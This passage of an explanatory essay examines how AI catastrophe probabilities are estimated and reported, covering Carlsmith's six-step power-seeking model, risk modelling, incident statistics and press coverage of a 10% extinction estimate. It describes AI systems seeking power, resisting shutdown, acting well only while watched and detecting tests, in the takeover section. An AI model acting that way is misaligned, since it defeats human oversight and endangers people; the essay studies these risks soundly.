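Skill and risk estimates could still be related despite a correlation near zero, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. Suppose only 40% of the variation in accuracy scores reflects lasting skill. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as about 0.3 × √0.4, or 0.19. With 169 people, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.15 in either direction. The study would probably have detected a strong relationship but could have missed a modest one. Most of the questions were also unrelated to AI.

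People who underestimated AI progress have reason to take rapid progress more seriously and raise their risk estimates, although LEAP's conditional forecasts suggest only a modest increase. Someone whose estimate dates from 2022 should probably make that adjustment. LEAP's panel answered in mid-2026, when all four outcomes were public, so raising its estimates again for the same reason would count the evidence twice.

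The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. A consistent link between participants' accuracy and their risk estimates would be a better reason to revise a published estimate. If the participants who did best on the AI questions had also given clearly higher risk estimates for 2100, and the same held on a second set of questions, the institute could justify giving them more weight and raising its figure. If they had given lower estimates, the institute could justify lowering its figure.

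### Carlsmith's six steps

A different approach is to list the steps that would have to happen before a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the results. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for a catastrophe in which AI systems take power from humans by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

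| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
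| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the argument is about steps 3 to 5. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, because current training methods select for good behaviour without directly controlling a system's objectives. But developers need only prevent power-seeking in the situations a system encounters, and he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it. He therefore gave step 3 a probability of only 40%.

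For step 4, he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings and companies to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he was pessimistic about cooperation between countries and expected the least cautious developers to put pressure on the rest. He thought humanity might well recover control even after a trillion dollars of damage, since that is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

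In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new probabilities for the steps, so readers can't tell what he had changed his mind about. The total would double if he raised step 3 alone from 40% to 78%, or if he raised each of the first five steps by about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%. The first revision would reflect a major change of view on a technical question, while the second could reflect slightly greater pessimism about everything. Publishing only the new total loses much of the benefit of separate steps.

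The estimate was also unstable from the start. Carlsmith reported that his central figure moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

The number of steps can also affect the estimate. People may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final estimate. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, and twelve multiply to 28%. Carlsmith tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the versions.

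Other errors could make the estimate too high. Carlsmith felt that the argument described "a very specific way things could go", and he expected most such visions of the future to be wrong. He also noted that the people he discussed the subject with most were heavily selected for being worried about it. That selection effect can influence every step of an estimate, so breaking the estimate into steps doesn't remove it.

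Even so, separate steps let a forecaster say what evidence should change the total. If systems with the three properties clearly existed, step 1 would rise to 100% and the total to 7.9%. If convincing tests then showed that developers could reliably prevent power-seeking in real use, and the forecaster lowered step 3 to 10%, the total would be 2.0%. The forecaster would also have to reconsider the other steps each time. Part of Carlsmith's optimism about step 3 came from having 50 years to work on the problem, and systems that arrived early would leave less time.

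### When the steps are uncertain

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and an analyst thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, independently of the others. The probability of the catastrophe then depends on how many of the six are 0.9.

| Steps at 0.9 | Chance of this combination | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.7% |
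| 3 | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53.1% |

The mean probability is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, and the median is 2.0%. About two-thirds of the combinations fall below the mean. More than half of the mean comes from the 11% of combinations in which five or six steps have a probability of 0.9.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, applies this reasoning to a slightly modified version of Carlsmith's steps. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. Multiplying their average answers for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe if artificial general intelligence is invented, and asking for the overall chance directly gave 23.2%. But the author treats the spread of answers as uncertainty about each step, argues that "means are misleading" for such models, and reaches a best estimate of 1.6%.

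Most combinations give a low risk, as the essay says, but that doesn't justify reporting 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. An analyst who doesn't know which combination is correct should average over all of them, just as someone who doesn't know which of several experts is right should average their answers. When the steps are independent, that average equals the product of the steps' individual averages, however uncertain each step is, so uncertainty alone can't bring 18.7% down to 1.6%.

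The spread does show the value of learning more about each step, as the essay also argues. In the six-step example, the estimate rises from 4.7% to 7.0% if one step's probability turns out to be 0.9, and falls to 2.3% if it turns out to be 0.3.

Correlation between the steps changes the mean itself. If the six probabilities are either all 0.9 or all 0.3, perhaps because every step depends on how hard AI systems are to control, the mean rises to 26.6%. Even a one-in-ten chance that the steps are linked this way would raise the mean from 4.7% to 6.9%.

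Carlsmith's multiplication allows for correlation, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But Carlsmith warns that forecasters may not fully imagine a world in which they have, which would make the later probabilities, and the total, too low. For example, if AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would know that earlier safeguards had failed and should probably be much less confident about the remaining ones.

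Ignoring correlation between alternative routes to catastrophe instead makes the total probability too high, as it would for the overlapping risks in the Delphi study.

### Risk models for AI systems

Nuclear engineers also multiply the probabilities of steps, but they can often take the failure rate of a pump or valve from its operating history. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this approach is hard to apply to AI. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with further training or a new release. It may also fail in a way that nobody anticipated.

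They therefore ask assessors to work forwards from what an AI system can do and backwards from the harm to be avoided. Assessors record their assumptions and place each likelihood in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude. Bands are a reasonable response to weak evidence, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If an analyst knows each of three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of up to a thousand. Bands also hide some real changes, such as an increase from 2% to 8% when the band runs from 1% to 10%.

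Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim for numerical estimates. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios to represent the many combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. In their cybersecurity example there were 560 combinations.
2. Describe each scenario by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
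3. Estimate these quantities without AI, using past attacks where possible.
4. Choose indicators of what AI models can do, which at present are mostly benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' estimates many times and combine them, to get a range for the yearly damage.

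Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, an attack has four stages that each succeed half the time, and a successful attack causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is 1,000 × 0.5⁴ × $1 million, or $62.5 million a year. If AI raises the success rate of each stage from 50% to 60%, the expected damage roughly doubles, to about $130 million. If AI also lets each group make 15 attempts instead of ten, the expected damage is about $194 million, roughly three times the original figure.

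A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the particular danger. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to several kinds of attack, but human experts joined a Delphi study for only one scenario. The researchers also experimented with AI models simulating experts to produce estimates on a larger scale.

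In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved one person in a field with plenty of past cases. A reviewer would have much less evidence for judging whether an AI system could take control of a power grid and keep it.

Several simplifications probably make the results too low for the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues set the probability of routes outside the model to zero. If the modelled routes have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the omitted ones have an independent 2% chance, the true total is about 3%, but the model's estimate is only 1%. They also treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. The experts' ranges reflect uncertainty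 about typical values more than the possibility of a rare, enormous loss, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately. The baseline in step 3 doesn't exist for a loss of control over AI, because that danger can't arise without AI.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems from a workshop with 22 experts, which concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. Most models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". Accounting for correlations is laborious, because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. There are also no AI-caused catastrophes to check the finished model against. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions. These may give different estimates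 of the damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent the most.

Tests of AI systems can gradually replace judgement about individual steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which treat an expert's estimate as a starting point and adjust it as results come in. Suppose an expert gives an attack stage a 40% chance of success and considers that judgement worth five trials, two of them successful. If attackers then succeed in only one of ten realistic tests, the new estimate is

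(2 + 1) / (5 + 10) = 20%

This halves the estimated risk from any route that depends on the stage. Nine successes in ten trials would have raised the estimate to 73%. The result still depends on treating the expert's opinion as worth five trials, but readers can at least examine that choice.

Real losses can also contradict a model. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and consistently measured losses don't rise, somebody should review its estimates. The lack of a rise could justify a lower figure for ordinary cybercrime, but it would be much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a model can be wrong about common attacks and right about rare ones, or the reverse.

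### From small accidents to large ones

Large earthquakes are rare, but small ones are common, and the number of earthquakes falls in a fairly regular way as magnitude increases. Seismologists can therefore use small earthquakes to help estimate the rate of large ones. To do the same for AI, an analyst would need a count of incidents and a severity distribution, which describes how quickly incidents become rarer as the harm increases. One common choice is a power law, in which the yearly number of incidents with harm of at least x is

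N(x) = N₀ × (x / x₀)^(−α)

Here N₀ is the yearly number of incidents above a small threshold x₀, and α is the tail exponent. Large incidents are more common relative to small ones when α is smaller.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI causes ten incidents a year that each kill at least ten people.

| Tail exponent α | At least 1 million deaths | At least 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 a year | 1 in 900 a year |
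| 0.7 | 1 in 320 a year | 1 in 34,000 a year |
| 0.9 | 1 in 3,200 a year | 1 in 1.3 million a year |

With 50 incidents and a best estimate of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval for α would run from about 0.5 to 0.9. Estimates of the yearly risk that a tenth of humanity dies could then differ by a factor of more than a thousand and still be consistent with the same data. The rate implied by LEAP's median expert, about 1 in 1,400 a year, lies inside that range, but so does a rate several hundred times lower.

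The choice of curve can matter even more than the exponent. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which proposes combining scenarios with statistical estimates of harm, uses an exponential distribution as one simple case. If deaths per incident followed that distribution and averaged 1,000, an incident that killed 800 million people would be practically impossible. But incidents that each killed a few dozen people might fit an exponential curve and a power law about equally well.

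Some evidence from nuclear power suggests that such a curve can be stable. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) divides nuclear incidents between 1957 and 2011 into five successive groups of 25 and finds the same power-law pattern of large losses in each. The paper also explains why the average past loss can mislead. A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite average, so the average recorded loss jumps whenever a new worst accident occurs.

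Wang (2026) tested the extrapolation directly on language models in *ERRORQUAKE*. He put 10,000 factual questions to 21 openly available models and scored their errors by severity, from slight imprecision to invention. He then used the errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.44. They were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none.

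Mild and severe errors had become rarer at about the same rate on both sets of questions, so the exponent was not the problem. Hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and results on the easy questions could not be used to predict how many more. Most minor errors came from recalling a fact wrongly, while fabrication was much more common among the severe ones. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher and measures wrong answers rather than deaths. Still, it gives a concrete reason to doubt that incidents with AI systems doing easy work can be used to predict what happens when companies give them harder work.

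### What the incident records lack

Grey and Segerie report that the AI Incident Database held more than 1,000 cases in 2025. The cases range from self-driving car crashes to biased hiring decisions and include events that nearly caused harm. There are enough cases to fit a curve, but the records have several gaps.

Uneven reporting can distort the estimated exponent. Suppose AI causes 100 incidents that each kill at least ten people, and one of them kills more than 1,000. The true exponent is then about 1. If the database misses nine-tenths of the smaller incidents but includes the large one, an analyst will find an exponent of about 0.5. In the example above, that error would make the death of a tenth of humanity look thousands of times more likely than it should.

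Jackson and colleagues add that sources often give very different damage figures for the same kind of event. It can also be hard to establish how much AI contributed. Databases of software vulnerabilities, for instance, usually don't record whether an attacker used AI, even when other sources confirm that one did. As AI becomes a normal part of criminals' work, attacks without AI will become harder to find for comparison.

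An analyst also needs to know how much people use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, finds that incidents seem to be falling relative to use while the largest losses are rising. The second trend could easily raise the risk of catastrophe more than the first lowers it. In the example, lowering the exponent from 0.8 to 0.7 makes the death of a tenth of humanity about six times as likely, so the number of incidents would have to fall by more than 80% to offset this.

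Before using such a curve to revise a published estimate, researchers should test it on incidents they did not use to fit it. They could fit the curve to a few years of consistently recorded incidents and predict how many larger ones will follow. If the predictions were repeatedly accurate, a lasting fall in the exponent would justify raising the estimated risk of accidental catastrophe, and a drop in the number of incidents without a change in the exponent would justify lowering it.

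### Why a takeover might not follow the same curve

A curve fitted to accidents describes damage that nobody is trying to spread. Carlsmith contrasts an AI takeover with a nuclear meltdown, where radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to escape the people cleaning it up. AI systems seeking power would resist attempts to stop them, and a system that had already gained money or computing power would find it easier to gain more.

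His probabilities suggest a very different curve. If power-seeking AI systems cause $1 trillion of damage, he gives a 40% chance that they go on to disempower humanity. On a power law with an exponent of 1, an incident that causes at least $1 trillion of damage has a 1% chance of causing at least $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The comparison is loose because disempowerment has no obvious price, but it shows that the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on whether small failures tend to grow into large ones.

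In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) models a catastrophe as a fluctuating quantity crossing a threshold. He shows that the chance of a sudden, large transition closely matches the tail of the damage distribution only in certain circumstances. In others, a long record of minor damage could be of little help in estimating how close the threshold is.

Small incidents might even be a misleading sign, since more of them could mean either a higher or a lower chance of a takeover. An AI system with long-term goals could behave well for as long as it expected people to detect and stop it, so the absence of visible incidents would not show that it was safe. On the other hand, frightening failures could prompt protective measures, as some of LEAP's forecasters expected. Carlsmith considers both possibilities.

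For estimating the risk of a takeover, how AI systems behave is better evidence than how much damage they have done. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would add nothing to a curve of deaths, but the attack is relevant to whether AI systems in use will act outside the limits their developers set. If such behaviour kept returning after developers tried to correct it, forecasters would have good reason to raise their estimates for Carlsmith's third and fourth steps. If it became rarer as systems grew more capable, forecasters would have reason to lower those estimates, provided the systems couldn't tell when they were being tested. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were already worried that some systems can.

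## What do the public and the press take from the numbers?

On 9 September 2026, as news spread that researchers at Anthropic thought AI might kill everyone, Axios published an explainer on how that could happen. Under a subheading about how AI would "kill us all", it printed a bar chart from the Delphi study showing the likelihood of "catastrophic harm" by 2030, with "dangerous capabilities" highest, at 21.5%. Axios didn't mention that a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic harm. A reader could easily have concluded that experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI wiping out humanity within a few years.

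### How the Delphi figures changed on the way to readers

Axios could not have reported the chance of mass death instead of the 21.5%, because the Delphi study contains no such figure. The experts' severity ratings combined physical, financial and intangible harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as easily quantified financial loss. If a quarter of the catastrophes the experts had in mind would kill more than a million people, the chance of that many deaths from dangerous capabilities would be about 5%. That share is hypothetical, but it is consistent with the combined ratings.

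Even a reporter who read the abstract could miss part of the study's definition of a catastrophe. The abstract gives only two examples, a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, and intangible harms first appear in the executive summary.

The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), accurately lists deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives, but its wording on probability is less careful. Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, describes "at least a 10 per cent probability" of catastrophic outcomes from AI, which merges 18 separate risks into one. This isn't false, since a single risk already had 21.5%, but readers can't tell that 10% is the minimum for each of the 18. The release also introduces the forecasts with "if no action is taken to reduce risk", although the experts had assumed business as usual,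 which is not the same as doing nothing.

The 10% figure carries more weight in the press release than in the paper. Saeri and colleagues use it only as a reference level for comparing the 24 risks, and they warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. In the press release, their co-author Neil Thompson says that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as intolerable. Most people would say the same of a 10% chance of a million deaths, but the experts' 10% could also refer to an expensive cyberattack that killed nobody.

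IDM gave the full definition in its second sentence, so an accurate report can be short. But it misreported a different number, saying that an earlier tournament, XPT, had put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. That was the median for about 30 AI experts, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. IDM probably copied the error from the Delphi paper, which attributes the 3% to "forecasters" in general.

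The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites the same tournament but gives only the 0.38% figure, which it attributes to superforecasters and other experts together. A reader of both articles would see two estimates from the same tournament, one eight times the other, with no explanation for the difference.

### One post, several forecasts

The September alarm began on the 8th, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post had drawn more than 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fortune (2026) called it the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill all humans. He added,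 "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

Hubinger's post includes an event, a deadline and a statement that the number is his own. It gives no reasoning and no upper limit, so it is consistent with both 11% and 60%. He wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans and that "I" put the chance above 10%, so a hurried reader could mistake his number for the company's.

Many reports kept these details. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* both quoted the sentence with its deadline and the word "personally". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explained that Anthropic had not officially adopted the estimate, and that Hubinger considered the risk from today's models low. Mistakes were more common in headlines, opening lines and paraphrases:

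- Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That fits Coxon's post, which mentioned the end of the decade, but Hubinger's deadline was about six years later.
- Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger exactly and then restates his estimate as the chance that AI "will destroy us by 2030".
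- The Irish Times moved the deadline to the next football World Cup, also in 2030, and attributed the forecast to a "whistleblower". Coxon was the one who had resigned, while Hubinger still worked at Anthropic.
- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, rounds "more than 10%" down to 10%. The article's summary also replaces the deadline with "in the future" and adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post.
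- Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* has a headline about companies "knowing" that AI could kill all humans. The probability appears only in the article.

An earlier deadline makes the probability much lower. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean about a 4% chance by the summer of 2030. Hubinger was worried about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, so he presumably expects less of the risk in the early years and would give an even lower figure for 2030.

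Some wording weakened the claim. Axios' explainer began by reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, a phrase that would also cover a chance of one in a million.

### What the 10% stood next to

News reports compared Hubinger's estimate with those of other famous people more often than with a panel's. CBS News quoted executives' earlier warnings but no survey. Axios listed 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei for things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's estimate looks ordinary beside these, but Axios gave no deadline for any of them. Deadlines matter because a 10% chance of extinction over a century, at a steady rate, means only about a 1% chance in the first decade.

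The list also left out Hinton's own opinion of such numbers. Axios' explainer, published the same day, quoted him telling CNN that anyone who estimates these probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

LEAP and AIRO allow a closer comparison, although neither published a forecast for 2036. The table's figures for that year are based on a constant yearly rate between the dates they did forecast.

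| Source | Event | Probability by September 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% |
| AIRO's models (median) | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | About 2.1% |
| LEAP's experts (median) | Same | About 0.8% |
| LEAP's superforecasters (median) | Same | About 0.3% |

Hubinger's estimate is more than twelve times that of LEAP's median expert, even though the event he describes is far worse and should therefore be less likely. A reader who saw only his figure would not know how unusual it is outside the AI safety community, though the gap doesn't show that he is wrong.

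A journalist could also have made him look typical. AI Impacts' latest survey gives a median of 10%, and the AI safety leaders at the February summit gave 25%. Both surveys counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and they asked about the rest of the century or about no particular period. His 10% matches the AI Impacts median by coincidence, since the two figures answer quite different questions.

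A few writers did look for a panel's estimate. Harford gave Hubinger's figure alongside AIRO's. According to Insider.gr, *Bloomberg* cited the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys and called them the best attempt it knew of. *The Irish Times* used older estimates, comparing the 30.5% chance that nine forecasters gave in 2023 of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 with the 2.1% chance that XPT's superforecasters gave of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100.

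The Irish Times quotes a book on prediction by the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who concludes that such predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Part of the spread arises because the 30.5% estimate runs to 2200 and the 2.1% estimate only to 2100. If the risk is the same every year, 30.5% by 2200 is equivalent to about 15% by 2100. That is still seven times 2.1%, and for a more severe event, so most of the disagreement she describes is real.

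A spread of answers within one survey can also mislead readers. At least three-quarters of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or more. Hanania, who advises non-experts to trust a consensus, finds none in their answers. The researchers do disagree widely about the size of the risk, but most of them don't consider it negligible.

### What a percentage conveys

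Several critics object mainly to attaching a number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from a senior Anthropic researcher and assume it is an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting such events. Shendruk writes that the number sounds scientific, as if Hubinger knew something others don't. The reposted essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* attributes this to a general bias. People take a quantified risk more seriously than one described in words because the probabilities they see usually come from some grounded method. The essay doesn't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and one of its authors advises LEAP.

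The critics make plausible claims about how readers think, but they don't test them on readers. Not all commentators reacted with deference. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated the statement as a threat. Others, according to Axios, saw it as a communications blunder, or as fear marketing a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Axios' journalists doubted the marketing explanation in their report on the three researchers' posts, because the dozens of insiders they had spoken to over several months sounded increasingly frightened.

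Axios also suggests that the number caused shock because people inside an AI company can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside hear a safety warning. Almost nobody would board a plane if its maker's head of safety gave a one-in-ten chance of disaster. If Hubinger meant the number as a probability, though, the public understood it correctly, since a 10% chance of extinction is alarming however uncertain he feels. But people had no way of knowing how he arrived at it.

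Experiments on other topics give some idea of how people respond to uncertain numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a factual figure, for example on immigration or global warming. Some saw the number alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that the true value could be higher or lower.

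People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This counts against the common fear that admitting uncertainty destroys trust. The finding applies only loosely to estimates of AI catastrophe, because the ranges described measurements of existing facts. The Delphi study's interval of 16.9% to 26.4% reflects only the choice of experts, so readers who mistook it for the full uncertainty about the danger could trust the figure too much.

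Words alone also convey probability less accurately than words paired with numbers. The IPCC defines its likelihood terms numerically, so that "very likely" means more than 90% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), by David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, describes a study in which 223 people put numbers on these terms in sentences from the panel's reports. Their answers were systematically too close to 50%. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought answers closer to the official meanings, whatever people's political views. A later study by Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages.

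If readers treat AI forecasts the same way, describing a catastrophe as "very unlikely" will make it sound more probable than intended. The term would also cover both the 0.3% that LEAP's median expert gave for 2030 and the 5% for 2100. According to Insider.gr, *Bloomberg*'s short answer to whether AI will kill everyone was "probably not, but the odds remain worryingly high". That could fairly describe a 1% chance or a 40% chance, so readers need the figures that follow it.

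### An audience before and after

Kestin and Soares measured how a public event at Harvard changed people's own estimates. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that language models may be better able to understand human values because they learned from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

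The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The change depended strongly on how much participants already knew about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
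| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the event seems to have caused the later difference between them. The apparent fall among experts means little, because it is based on two people.

Kestin and Soares report that the results are 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis as under the hypothesis that upward and downward changes were equally common. The calculation is

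(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The numerator uses the proportions the survey found, which gives the largest possible ratio. Averaging over every possible proportion, with each treated as equally likely beforehand, gives about 590. Both ratios make coincidence a poor explanation for the shift, but they don't show what caused it. Kestin and Soares note that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a conclusion may feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. The survey also had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

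The audience had also chosen to attend, and only 89 of roughly 180 people answered both surveys. Moving up by one answer range in the middle of the scale counted as 20 points, so the average rise of 6.4 points came from large jumps by a third of these respondents. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study.

The share of the audience who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence increased most among people who had known little about the subject. An hour of discussion can't have supplied the missing evidence about AI catastrophe, so at least some of that confidence is hard to justify.

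Hubinger's post probably reached many people like the Harvard newcomers, since Axios reports that millions had just discovered that AI researchers calculate the risk of extinction. It may have changed their views more than those of people who already followed the debate. But the Harvard audience heard an hour of arguments, while most readers of the news got a sentence and a percentage. The study can't separate the effect of an argument from that of a number.

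### When a figure changes

A changed forecast can show that forecasters have learned something, or that they were wrong before. The best evidence on how the public reacts to revisions comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on how scientists and politicians talked about COVID-19 models. Downplaying the uncertainty could raise support for the science in the short term, but later reversals in the projections could weaken that gain or reduce trust in science.

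Hubinger's figure would be vulnerable to this. If he announced 5% next year, readers who had taken the first number for a measurement would have reason to feel misled, though those who knew it was a personal judgement might find the change unremarkable. Within weeks, people could compare COVID-19 projections with the number of deaths, but an estimate of AI catastrophe can change many times before anything happens to test it, so the public can judge the revisions only by the forecaster's explanation.

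People also see trends in revisions. Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen found in *Forecasting forecasts* (2015) that people who saw an earlier and a later forecast tended to expect the next one to move in the same direction. A rational forecaster's revisions have no such predictable direction. When the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth rose from 1.2% to 3.1%, a reader who saw both figures would probably have expected it to keep rising, but it fell sharply within days.

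Three small rises in a row are no good reason to expect a fourth, but readers of AIRO's weekly updates will have many chances to make this mistake. LEAP's experts gave a much lower figure for 2100 than XPT's had, and most of the difference probably comes from who answered. Readers could make the opposite mistake here and take the lower figure as an admission that the earlier experts exaggerated.

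A publisher can reduce both misunderstandings by stating what changed. The Forecasting Research Institute fixed an error when it corrected its description of LEAP's 23% figure for rapid AI progress, and calling that change an update would have concealed the error. By contrast, a forecaster whose estimate falls from 0.3% to 0.23% after an uneventful year has made no mistake and has hardly changed their mind.

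### Reporting practices

Experiments support printing a number beside words such as "unlikely", and giving a numerical range rather than a vague warning that the figure is uncertain. None of the experiments described here showed people a probability of AI catastrophe, so both recommendations assume that readers treat such numbers much as they treat climate or immigration figures. A reporter who gives a range should also explain whether it measures disagreement between forecasters, one person's doubt or the variation expected between samples.

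A report of a forecast should state the event, deadline and conditions. Coverage of the Delphi study and Hubinger's post left out some of these details, so readers got a different forecast from the one the experts had made. If the report compares the forecast with a panel's, it should choose a panel that answered a similar question or explain how the question differed. If the figure has been revised, the report should give the old number and the reason for the change. Readers could then tell whether a correction or new evidence had changed the figure, but neither the COVID-19 experiments nor the Harvard survey shows that this would preserve their trust.

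Two sentences are enough to report the September forecast accurately. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years, and he has not published a calculation behind the figure. In a panel survey in late spring 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

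## Should governments act on the numbers?

Governments may have to decide whether to restrict AI long before anyone can check the published probabilities of catastrophe. In 2024, two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that governments should make that decision without the numbers. They republished their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in autumn 2026, when estimates of existential risk were influencing public debate more than ever. Their concern is with governments, which can impose burdens on people because of a number those people reject. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as a guide for companies.

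### The case against using the estimates

Governments usually base risk estimates on past cases or a well-tested theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither exists for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows how likely developers are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

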